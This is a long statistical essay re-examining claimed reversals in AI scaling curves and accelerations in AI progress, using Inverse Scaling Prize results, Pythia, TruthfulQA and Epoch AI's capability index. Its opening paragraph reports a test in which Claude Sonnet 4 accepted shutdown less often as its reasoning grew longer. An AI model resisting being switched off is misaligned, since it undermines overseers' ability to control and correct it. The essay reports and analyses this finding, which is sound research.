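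They also ran 15 safety tests and highlighted one, Survival Instinct, because its trend was clear. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. With 953 questions, that drop is about 5.7 standard errors, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 15 tests and nine models. This is good evidence about that model's answers to those questions, but most of the other safety results were flat or noisy.

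Later studies help to separate the effect of length from that of confusion. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses per question from ten models. Shorter reasoning was usually more accurate within a question, but the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors more consistently than length did. Removing those lines from failed responses raised accuracy substantially. Responses are therefore long partly because the model has taken wrong turns, which also seem to damage the reasoning that follows.

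In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested models that reason about images. They compared answers within the same response by cutting the reasoning short after every step and forcing the model to answer. On VMCBench, a multiple-choice test, the model MM-Eureka scored 75.8% with no reasoning and 76.4% with its full reasoning. It would have scored 86.0% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer, but that figure is inflated because it takes the best of many attempts. A model that guessed afresh among four options at each of ten steps would hit the right answer at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost correct answers more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), even though lucky guesses are easier on multiple-choice questions. This reply is reasonable, but full reasoning still produced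 a small net gain over no reasoning on this test.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, report that accuracy falls with longer reasoning when the prompt contains distractors, which agrees with the results on the counting tasks. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds an inverted U on questions that a model solves only some of the time, with accuracy highest near the average length of its correct responses. Part of that shape comes from the method, which measures a response's length in standard deviations from that average. If a question has only two correct responses, both are within one standard deviation of the average whatever their lengths, so only wrong responses can appear at the extremes.

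A reversal on one axis does not imply a reversal on another. Gema and colleagues found that performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks declined very little with longer reasoning.

### Models that do not belong on the same curve

Models in a released family are built in only roughly the same way, so a dip at one size could come from a different amount of training data per parameter, a different architecture, or different post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant).

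Mixture-of-experts models are a common difficulty because they use only some of their parameters on each token. In six of Saxena and colleagues' 16 significant reversals, the "larger" model is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active. A dense 4B model, which uses all of its parameters, does more computation per token. If the models were plotted by active parameters, the 30B model would come before the 4B one, and a lower score for the 30B model would be ordinary positive scaling.

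Uneven tuning is harder to spot. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with many settings of the learning rate and other hyperparameters. When they took the best of 4 or 16 settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. One appeared with 64 settings and became accurate with 256. Small models were the most sensitive to the settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random settings at each size, the chance of finding at least one that good is therefore 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. If a developer tries the same small number of settings at every size, the small models may be poorly tuned, which makes the curve too steep at the start and can create a false break where the tuning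 becomes adequate.

A reasonable rule for deciding what to do with an odd model is:

1. Before looking at the scores, list each model's total and active parameters, training tokens, architecture, tuning and post-training.
2. If the models differ in a quantity such as tokens, use an axis that includes it, such as compute. With enough models, fit parameters and tokens as separate variables.
3. If they differ in kind, and there are several models of each kind at overlapping sizes, add a term for the difference or draw a separate curve for each kind.
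4. If only one model is different, leave it out of the main test. A term for a single model would fit its score exactly, which has the same effect.
5. Publish the result with and without the odd model.

If the reversal disappears when the odd model is dropped, the evidence for it concerns that model rather than scale. But if there were only four sizes, the test may be too weak to detect a real turn with the remaining three. In that case, it is better to train or find another comparable model than to keep the odd one.

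### The prompt and the answer format

A prompt can create a reversal if it suits some model sizes better than others. Adding worked examples is a useful check. In the controlled setup, they removed most of the inverse scaling on Grades Regression. Without them, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor of grades, and more on sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer. Worked examples can also introduce a reversal. On Into the Unknown, a single example turned PaLM's unclear curve into a strong U shape.

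The answer format can matter as much as the wording. Some small models fail a multiple-choice test because they do not produce a letter, and the software that extracts the result misreads some long answers. Such misreadings are another possible explanation for Hakim's finding that large models improved when told to be brief, since short answers are easier to extract correctly. A sign of such format problems is that the share of unreadable or cut-off answers changes with model size. Reading a sample of the failures would show whether the models or the scoring software made the mistakes.

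### The same task in two studies

Lourie, Hu and Cho's re-analysis shows how much such details might matter across many tasks. They used results from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. Lourie and colleagues plotted performance against pretraining loss and called a task predictable if the points closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as y = a·exp(cx) + b, where x is the loss and y the score. They classed only 18 tasks (39%) as predictable and sorted the other 28 into inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, trendless and breakthrough scaling, the last being a sudden S-shaped improvement.

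The classification is the weak part. Lourie and colleagues show the curves in each group but give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, and they did not test whether noise could explain the irregular shapes. A task with too few questions could look noisy, trendless or nonmonotonic even if true performance improved smoothly. The 39% is also an imprecise estimate for tasks in general. If the 46 tasks were a random sample, the 95% interval would be 25% to 53%, so predictable tasks could be a slight majority.

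They also compared ten tasks that appear in both that study and the DataDecide results of Magnusson and colleagues, and highlighted three whose curves differed. Performance on MMLU improved in both, but the curves had different shapes and amounts of noise. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in the first study but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide. BoolQ had a visible trend only in the first study.

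On BoolQ, as Lourie and colleagues point out, the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of loss for the trend to show, so the two results do not conflict. On CommonsenseQA, the curve really does change shape, but the cause is unknown because the studies used different architectures, prompts, numbers of worked examples and, for this task, numbers of answer options. Fewer options raise the score expected from guessing. Running both sets of models through the same test software would show whether the models or the test produced the difference.

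Lourie and colleagues left out another overlapping task, SIQA, because its answer labels were incorrect in the software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some experiments. Incorrect labels can produce perfect inverse scaling. If the labels on a two-option test are all swapped, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly scores 40%, and one that answers 90% correctly scores 10%.

Other research gives more reason for optimism about prediction. Lourie and colleagues cite three studies, including the one by Gadre and colleagues whose data they used, in which task performance was roughly linear in a simple transformation of pretraining loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their size, architecture and hyperparameters differ. These results are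 compatible with a curve that changes shape when the test format or training data changes.

They are also compatible with a reversal. If loss determines performance, models with the same loss should get the same score, but that score could still fall and then rise as loss decreases. A demanding test for a U-shaped curve is therefore to plot score against loss for models trained on the same data with different combinations of parameters and tokens. If they all follow the same U, one badly trained model or an unusual ratio of tokens to parameters is unlikely to be the cause.

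## The Inverse Scaling Prize results tested again

Of the two PaLM curves tested so far, Negation QA passed the sampling-error test for a U shape and Into the Unknown did not. The table below shows the results of the same four-size test for all eleven tasks, newly calculated from the published scores and question counts. Neither Wei and colleagues nor McKenzie and colleagues published such tests.

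As before, the fall is the change from the average of the smaller models to the model at the turning point, and the rise is the change from that model to the average of the larger models. The turning point is 8B for Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction, and 62B for the other tasks. Each change is in percentage points, with its z-value in brackets, and a task counts as U-shaped only if both z-values exceed 1.95. The seed limit is the standard deviation across seeds, assumed equal at every model size, above which the rise's z-value would drop below 1.95.

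| Task | Published label | Fall (z) | Rise (z) | Seed limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation QA | U-shaped | 16.0 (4.8) | 11.0 (2.9) | 2.9 | U for these models, uncertain for the recipe |
| Memo Trap | U-shaped | 13.1 (6.9) | 9.2 (4.2) | 2.9 | Partial recovery, uncertain for the recipe |
| Modus Tollens | U-shaped | 100.0 (undefined) | 66.9 (72) | 28 | Real change in answers, no evidence about reasoning |
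| Sig Figs | U-shaped | 12.5 (32) | 33.1 (72) | 12 | U |
| Hindsight Neglect | U-shaped | 26.7 (7.4) | 46.6 (17) | 19 | U, with the strongest recovery |
| Resisting Correction | U-shaped | 19.8 (33) | 6.9 (11) | 2.8 | Partial recovery, uncertain for the recipe |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | Inverse | 2.4 (8.5) | 0.1 (1.2) | none | At the floor, cannot show a turn |
| Into the Unknown | Inverse | 14.0 (10) | 0.7 (0.4) | none | A fall, then undecided |
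| Redefine | Inverse | 11.4 (6.8) | −12.6 (−6.3) | none | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | Inverse | 1.15 (unknown) | 0.5 (unknown) | at most 0.18 | Probably a fall and a partial recovery |
| Repetitive Algebra | Positive | −13.7 (−7.3) | 46.0 (25) | 17 | Positive |

All six U labels hold up after allowing for noise from the choice of questions. They also hold after a Bonferroni correction for eleven tasks, although Negation QA only just passes, with a corrected p-value of 0.048. The z-values for Sig Figs are probably too high, because its questions come from templates and are not fully independent. But its U label would fail the test only if its 20,897 questions were equivalent to fewer than about 80 independent ones.

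The six tasks differ more in how much seed variance their results can withstand. On Negation QA, Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, a seed standard deviation of about 3 points would be enough to overturn the rise, and Magnusson and colleagues measured up to 2 points at 1B on most tasks. McKenzie and colleagues disputed the U labels for these same three tasks on other grounds. On Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, the fall is less certain than the rise, but overturning it would take seed standard deviations of 5.2 and 9.3 points respectively, so both curves are fairly secure.

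Redefine is the only task where the evidence clearly supports inverse scaling over PaLM's whole range. Each of its three drops is at least 3.6 standard errors.

### The odd model at one end and the single model at the other

Four of the six U shapes disappear when PaLM 1B is left out. That model was trained on 40 billion tokens, while the others were trained on 780 billion. Without it, Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction improve at every step. Memo Trap still falls from 8B to 62B and then recovers, but the fall is only 2.5 points, or 1.2 standard errors. Negation QA and Sig Figs are the only tasks that show a U across the three comparable models.

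The falls also appear in the other model families that McKenzie and colleagues tested. On Hindsight Neglect, scores in these families start near chance and drop below it at around 10 zettaFLOPs of training compute. A 1B model trained on 780 billion tokens would have used about 4.7 zettaFLOPs, so it would probably have scored near chance too. On Modus Tollens, the small models in all of these families score near 100% and the large ones near zero. Most of the families also get steadily worse on Memo Trap. It is therefore reasonable to accept the falls, but the evidence for the recoveries has to come from PaLM.

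On Negation QA, Memo Trap and Sig Figs, the recovery depends entirely on PaLM 540B. On the other three U-shaped tasks, PaLM 62B already scored at least five standard errors above PaLM 8B. The first three tasks therefore have stronger evidence than the other three for a fall among comparable models, but weaker evidence for a recovery.

The same 540B model also produced every final score. It beat the 62B model on nine of the ten tasks scored by accuracy, but these gains are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. If that one training run happened to go unusually well, it would have inflated all nine.

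Other model families provide some independent support. McKenzie and colleagues saw signs of recovery on Resisting Correction in OPT, Gopher and Chinchilla, though Chinchilla was the only one of the three whose largest model beat its smallest. They also saw signs of recovery on Hindsight Neglect in OPT and in FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on highly rated answers. FeedME recovered on Negation QA as well, but most other families did worst on that task at their largest size. No other family recovered as strongly as PaLM on Sig Figs.

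### Modus Tollens

The answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes". A reader pointed this out in a comment on the organisers' announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, and asked whether anyone had tried varying the answer. McKenzie and colleagues later listed the lack of variation as a limitation and said it was probably why most scores were close to 0% or 100%.

PaLM's scores of 100.0, 0.0, 57.7 and 76.0 could therefore reflect a changing preference for one word, with no change in logical ability. The seed limit of 28 points is also less reassuring than it looks, because the seed standard deviation would be 50 points if retraining a model could flip its preference, with each answer equally likely.

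A better test would mix valid arguments with an equal number of invalid ones. A model that always gave the same answer would then score 50%. McKenzie and colleagues did check a different flaw. Fewer than 10% of the questions had grammatical errors, and removing those questions made very little difference.

### Pattern Matching Suppression

PaLM's four scores on this task were 4.8%, 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.1%. With 1,428 questions, 0.1% means one or two right answers. An exact test of two right answers against none gives a one-sided p-value of 0.25, so the final gain is not evidence of recovery.

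The evidence for the published label of inverse scaling is also weak. Guessing between the two options would score 50%, and even PaLM 1B scored far below that, so almost all of the decline must have happened at smaller scales. Consistent with this, McKenzie and colleagues found that the accuracy of Anthropic's models dropped sharply after about a billion training tokens at every size except the smallest, where it dropped later.

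Scoring the probability of the right option would be more informative here, because it could show a recovery even while accuracy stays at zero. The task is also vague, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires an "unexpected" ending without defining what counts as one.

### Prompt Injection

The loss on this task was 0.3 for the first model and 1.8, 2.2 and 1.7 for the next three, which correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 74%, 17%, 11% and 18% for the right continuation. The last model did better than the two before it but much worse than the first.

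Wei and colleagues published only average losses, which aren't enough to calculate a standard error. But with 1,000 questions, the final improvement of 0.5 would be significant unless the losses on individual questions had a standard deviation above about 5.7. A standard deviation that large is unlikely when the average loss is around 2, though a few questions with very high losses could produce it.

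Training variance is harder to dismiss because nobody has measured the standard deviation across seeds for this task. A standard deviation of 0.18 would overturn the recovery, even with unlimited questions.

The conflicting labels come from different ranges of scale. McKenzie and colleagues' inverted U peaks near 1 zettaFLOP, in the wide gap between PaLM 1B and 8B. Adding PaLM's improvement at 2,530 zettaFLOPs gives a curve that rises, falls and rises again, which neither "inverse" nor "inverted U" describes. The second-round announcement used a third label, "U-shaped", because it described the loss, which fell and then rose.

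### Errors that changed the labels

The PaLM study went through several versions, and the labels changed more than once.

The first version covered the four first-round winners and counted three as U-shaped. Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers, objected that the prompts differed from the contest's. Some tasks had a worked example that the originals lacked. Another task had fewer examples than the original, and its misleading examples were the suspected cause of the inverse scaling. Perez concluded that the results were not strong evidence against the trends the contest had found.

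Wei and colleagues then used the original prompts and counted two U-shaped tasks instead of three, which suggested that the changed prompts had created one of the reversals. But this second version contained swapped 62B scores for Hindsight Neglect and Negation QA. Once Wei corrected the swap, the count returned to three. Restoring the prompts therefore did not reduce the number of U-shaped tasks, though it is unclear whether they were the same three.

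The swap changed only one of the two labels. Hindsight Neglect is still U-shaped with the wrong score, at 46.7, 20.0, 29.0 and 88.3. Negation QA no longer shows a recovery, but a significance test would not have supported inverse scaling, because the 540B model's swapped score is only 1.5 standard errors below the average of the other three models. No statistical test could have detected the swap, which Wei found by running the tasks again.

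A later error came from the contest's organisers, who had released a faulty version of the Redefine dataset. Wei and colleagues used it in the fourth version of their paper and reported that the task still showed inverse scaling when the prompt included one worked example. With the corrected dataset, the scores were 64.8, 68.2, 67.1 and 69.1. Wei and colleagues label these scores flat in their table, but in their note on the correction they say that all the remaining inverse tasks became U-shaped. Neither description is quite right, because the scores rose by 4.3 points overall, which is 2.3 standard errors.

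They also corrected the number of training tokens for Anthropic's models from 850 billion to 400 billion. That halves those models' training compute and moves them along the horizontal axis, but it does not affect the PaLM labels.

Another change has no stated cause and does not appear in the list of corrections. An intermediate version, quoted in a comment on the second-round announcement, classified every task scored by accuracy except Redefine as U-shaped, nine in total. The final version counts six, with Pattern Matching Suppression and Into the Unknown reclassified as inverse and Repetitive Algebra as positive. A fixed minimum size for a fall or a rise would have made such changes easier to follow.

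### One worked example, or reasoning first

Wei and colleagues tested three alternatives to the default prompt. The "official" one-shot prompt adds a worked example drawn at random from the dataset, so it differs from question to question. The "controlled" one-shot prompt uses the same handwritten example every time. The chain-of-thought prompt uses that handwritten example with its reasoning written out. Comparing the last two separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the example.

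| Prompt | U-shaped | Inverse | Positive | Flat | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Official one-shot | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Controlled one-shot | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain of thought (10 tasks) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Scores can depend heavily on the choice of example. On Pattern Matching Suppression, PaLM 540B scored 24.4% with the official examples and 0.2% with the handwritten one. Wei and colleagues concluded that a single example turns every inverse curve U-shaped or flat, which therefore holds for the official prompts but not for the controlled ones.

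Reasoning removed the dip on three tasks by raising the scores of the larger models. On Negation QA, the controlled one-shot scores, from the smallest model to the largest, were 53.7, 54.7, 32.7 and 61.7 without reasoning and 53.7, 52.7, 69.3 and 89.0 with it. The 62B model gained 37 points, so it could answer many of these negated questions when it wrote out its steps. Scores on Hindsight Neglect and Into the Unknown improved in a similar way.

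Redefine's positive label reflects a new upward slope that comes mostly from the smallest model doing worse. Compared with the controlled prompt, reasoning raised the 540B model's score from 65.3% to 71.4% but lowered the 1B model's from 69.3% to 47.8%. Wei and colleagues suggest that 1B models have too little capacity for this kind of reasoning. On Resisting Correction, the 1B model's score fell from 96.1% to 0.8%.

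Reasoning also introduced new reversals. Accuracy on Pattern Matching Suppression rose from 1.8% at 1B to 87.1% at 8B, fell to 42.0% at 62B, and rose again to 52.2% at 540B. The 45-point fall is about 29 standard errors. Accuracy on Memo Trap peaked at 90.4% at 62B and fell to 82.5% at 540B, a drop of 5 standard errors. On Sig Figs, PaLM 540B scored 32.5% with reasoning, compared with 72.8% when given the same example without reasoning.

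Scores on Modus Tollens rose to at least 99.4% at every model size. The models may be reasoning correctly or may have become more inclined to answer "Yes", and we can't tell which from these questions.

McKenzie and colleagues tried up to 72 examples with Anthropic's models, Gopher and Chinchilla. More examples improved the trends on Pattern Matching Suppression, Prompt Injection, Repetitive Algebra and Modus Tollens, but made all three model families worse on Sig Figs, where a single example had raised PaLM 540B's score by 14 points. On Resisting Correction, accuracy followed another inverted U, rising with the number of examples and then falling at the two largest numbers.

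### GPT-4

After the contest, OpenAI gave McKenzie and colleagues results for GPT-4 and an early fine-tuned version on five of the tasks. The result for a sixth task, Hindsight Neglect, comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 report.

| Task | GPT-4 result | Bearing on the PaLM curve |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 100% | Supports a full recovery |
| Modus Tollens | Near perfect | Little, because every answer is "Yes" |
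| Repetitive Algebra | Near perfect | Agrees with positive scaling |
| Into the Unknown | Good | Suggests that performance can recover |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | Mixed, but above zero | Suggests that models can leave the floor |
| Memo Trap | Below chance, and below every GPT-3 model | Conflicts with a recovery |

These GPT-4 results cannot be plotted on a scaling curve because OpenAI has not published the model's size or training compute. McKenzie and colleagues also doubted whether GPT-4 belongs to the same model family as GPT-3, and they did not know whether the version tested on Hindsight Neglect had been fine-tuned with human feedback.

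Another possibility is that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on questions of this kind. A commenter on the second-round announcement raised this and suggested that future contests keep half of their winning tasks secret.

The results are still useful as single demonstrations. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three GPT-3 sizes and GPT-3.5 before reaching 100%, which shows that language models of this general type need not keep getting worse. Memo Trap shows that recovery in one model doesn't guarantee that a more capable one will do well. PaLM 540B recovered by 9 points on it, but GPT-4, a more capable model by most measures, did worse than any GPT-3 model.

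### Eight Pythia models followed through training

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, looked for inverse scaling during training. They tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens. Their twelve tests were the ten multiple-choice Prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

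For each test, they fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from log model size, log training tokens, and their interaction. A negative interaction means larger models lose more accuracy, or gain less, as training continues. They corrected the p-values for the false discovery rate.

All three effects were negative and significant on Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap, Pattern Matching Suppression and both versions of TruthfulQA. Into the Unknown, Modus Tollens and Sig Figs showed no clear pattern. On Resisting Correction, accuracy rose with both size and training, except that the 12B model, which had been among the best, declined late in its run.

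The regressions treat the 64 scores for each test as independent, but they come from only eight training runs. In the worst case, the eight checkpoints from each run would provide no more information about the effect of model size than one checkpoint. The t-values for size would then shrink by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and would have to exceed 2.45 to be significant.

| Test | Published t for model size | Worst-case t |
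|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, several right answers | −24.7 | −8.7 |
| TruthfulQA, one right answer | −10.9 | −3.9 |
| Memo Trap | −10.1 | −3.6 |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.2 | −1.5 |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | −3.2 | −1.1 |

The decline with size on TruthfulQA and Memo Trap is therefore secure, but the declines on the other two tasks could come from a few unusual runs. The true t-values lie between those in the two columns.

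This study can test only the falling half of the PaLM curves, because Pythia 12B used about 22 zettaFLOPs of training compute, less than the 37 used for PaLM 8B. The lack of a decline on Sig Figs and Negation QA is consistent with results from the other model families, whose performance on Negation QA drops below chance only at around 10 zettaFLOPs. The regression also fits straight lines, so it cannot detect a change in direction.

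On Resisting Correction, Pythia improved with size for most of the range between PaLM 1B and 8B, and only its largest model began to decline. PaLM's score fell by 19.8 points overall between those sizes, but it may therefore have risen first.

### TruthfulQA and newer models

TruthfulQA was an early example of inverse scaling. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) cites the original 2022 result, in which GPT-J 6B was 17% less truthful than GPT-Neo 125M.

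The broadest later test is *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026). For each pair of neighbouring sizes in a model family, it divides the change in TruthfulQA score by the change in score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Across 14 families, including Pythia, OPT, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, the ratio was negative at small sizes and positive at large ones. Since HellaSwag scores nearly always rise with size, this means TruthfulQA scores followed a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as models grew. The turning point differed between families. Families trained on carefully selected data, such as Phi, showed no fall at any size tested.

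This agrees with the decline in Pythia and is the best evidence that a U can recur across recipes. Noise would produce a U in a third of flat curves with three sizes, so it is unlikely to produce one in most of 14 families. But some families, such as MPT with its 7B and 30B models, had only two main sizes and could not show a change of direction on their own.

The paper's correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Truthfulness and reasoning have a correlation of −0.989 below the turning point, but the turning point is defined as the point where the ratio changes sign, so the relation below it has to be mostly negative. Two further correlations, with commonsense and knowledge, use the same TruthfulQA scores, so they are not independent confirmations.

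A direct retest of the Prize tasks would run the original prompts on a current model family with many sizes. Qwen2.5 has seven, which would put the threshold for detecting a turning point whose location isn't specified in advance at about 2.3 standard errors. But developers now train small models on far more data. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, and if the 0.5B model saw all of them, its training used about 54 zettaFLOPs, more than PaLM 8B's. If compute determines where these curves turn, even the smallest model could already be past the start of the fall, and the test would need early checkpoints or older families such as Pythia to detect the turn.

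## Breaks in the pace of AI progress over time

Tests for breaks also apply to model performance plotted against release date. These series can include models from every developer, so they have more data points than most scaling curves. A change in slope means AI progress has sped up or slowed down, but the cause is harder to identify than on a scaling curve because newer models differ from older ones in data and training methods as well as compute.

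### Two measures of progress

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models approach full marks, so measuring a long trend requires combining many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, so a model is predicted to score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They fitted these parameters to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. On the index's current scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

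METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times software engineers on a set of tasks, then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so analysts usually plot their logarithm, which turns a constant doubling time into a straight line.

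### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a break in the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 models, out of 149, that scored higher than every earlier model, and fitted two straight lines joined at the break. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. In METR's series, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

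The estimates are imprecise. When Epoch AI resampled the models, the 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

Epoch AI used BIC and AIC to compare the two joined lines with a single line, but did not compare them with a smooth curve. The table shows that comparison and one other, using the 17 published record scores. The second and fourth rows are new calculations.

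| Description | Parameters | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 237 | 50.4 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 180 | 48.6 |
| Two joined lines, bending in April 2024 | 4 | 138 | 47.0 |
| Separate lines before and after September 2024 | 4 | 133 | 46.3 |

All three alternatives have better BICs than the single line, but their BICs are too close to choose among them. (The last BIC would be 49.1 if the date of the split counted as a parameter.) The evidence for any bend is moderate. An F test on the joined lines gives a p-value of 0.007 if the date was named in advance. A sup-F test, which allows for the search over dates, raises the p-value to roughly 0.04.

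Epoch AI also reports that the joined lines had the lower BIC in about 80% of resampled datasets. That percentage is not the probability that the break is real. Resampling repeats some data points, which tends to favour the more flexible fit.

Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those fell within 97 days in the winter of 2021–22, when the record rose from 104.0 to 118.6. Those four models have few benchmark scores, and the interval for one, Gopher, runs from 82 to 110. The other two records before the break, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are almost a year apart and differ by 0.8 points. Without the first four records, the early trend would look nearly flat and the acceleration much larger than 1.85-fold. Epoch AI says its conclusions hold without the models from before 2023, and they probably do, but the size of the acceleration depends heavily on a few doubtful scores.

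The estimated break date, April 2024, is also puzzling because it falls five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. A possible explanation is that the fitted lines had to meet, which can make a sudden jump look like an earlier change in slope. Suppose the score jumped by 3 points in September and the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points per year. Extended backwards, the later line would meet the earlier one 3/7.2 of a year, or five months, before the jump, in April.

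Ho and colleagues had tested a similar method on simulated data. Their rule declared an acceleration if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. In simulations of steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. On real data, they found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just under their threshold. They call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further.

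### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more thorough attempt. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line that could have one break if BIC favoured it. The other five were smooth curves that accelerate at different rates, from a line with a small logarithmic term to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

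A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions instead. Its method, expanding-window evaluation, works like this:

1. Fit every curve to the data up to a starting date, leaving the later data out. The starting date was June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for METR's series.
2. Predict the scores over the next six months, and calculate the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss.
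3. Add the next data point to the fitting data and repeat until the data run out.
4. Average the errors for each curve. The curve with the lowest average wins.

Epoch AI chose six months as its main horizon in advance and also calculated errors for the next point alone and for 3, 9 and 12 months.

Suppose a score at equal intervals is 10, 12, 14, 16, 20, 24 and 28. A line fitted to the first four values predicts 18 for the fifth, which is 2 too low, and a curve that allows for a break does no better because those four values contain no break. A single line fitted to the first six values predicts 25.6 for the seventh, while two lines correctly predict 28. In expanding-window evaluation, a curve with a break therefore scores better only once some data from after the break are available for fitting.

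Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast. On any one of these measures, however, several of the accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

A single line fit the WeirdML V2 data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the data include only about a year from before reasoning models, so a real break could easily go undetected.

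### Why this is not a formal test

Epoch AI tested how robust each best-performing curve was by dropping one data point at a time and checking whether a different curve performed better. Any curve that beat the original in at least 5% of these reruns was added to a set of "best-performing" curves. With 20 data points or fewer, one such rerun is enough.

Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique "rather than a formal statistical test". The procedure checks whether the ranking depends on a single model, but it does not estimate the false-positive rate, which is how often an accelerating curve would rank first if progress were really steady. The reruns are not independent, because any two of them share almost all their data. The prediction errors also overlap, because one surprisingly strong model can count against a curve in several successive windows.

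The choice of candidate curves also affects the result. All five smooth curves can only bend upwards, so only the two candidates made of straight lines could represent a slowdown. A formal test would simulate steady progress with realistic noise, compare all the candidates on each simulated series, and count how often a curve with an acceleration was selected. Nobody appears to have done this for Epoch AI's eight curves.

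### Record scores

A series of record scores is a running maximum, so it can never fall. Record scores also tend to be too high because of the winner's curse, and this bias grows with the number of models. If several models are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the higher of two scores is 1.1 points too high on average, and the highest of ten is 3.1 points too high. Developers released far more models in 2025 than in 2022, so some of the acceleration could come from more chances to set a record.

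The effect is probably small, though. Going from two contenders to ten over two years would add about 1 point a year to the slope, and the slope of the ECI rose by 7.

Epoch AI tried to deal with such problems by preparing the data in four ways:

- **Records on release:** only models that beat all earlier ones.
- **Named releases:** the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
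- **Daily maximum:** the best score so far on each day.
- **Daily interpolation:** a straight line between successive records, read off once a day, so that frequent releases do not get extra weight.

The main conclusions were the same for all four versions. Named releases best address the running-maximum problem because they include models that fell short of the record. The daily versions address the frequency of releases but add no information. For example, the 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus become hundreds of data points that all depend on two models. Epoch AI allowed for this by dropping blocks of 10% of the data instead of single days.

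### The unit of measurement

Changing the ECI's zero or the size of its unit doesn't affect the ratio of 1.85 between the slopes, but stretching only part of the scale does. The record was about 127 at the break. If each point below 127 represented as much progress as 1.85 points above it, the bend would disappear, though the models would rank the same. The distances between models depend on the S-shaped formula, and other formulas might fit the benchmark scores nearly as well. It is therefore safer to claim that the ECI's slope changed than that capability itself grew 1.85 times as fast.

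Time horizons have a natural unit, but equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

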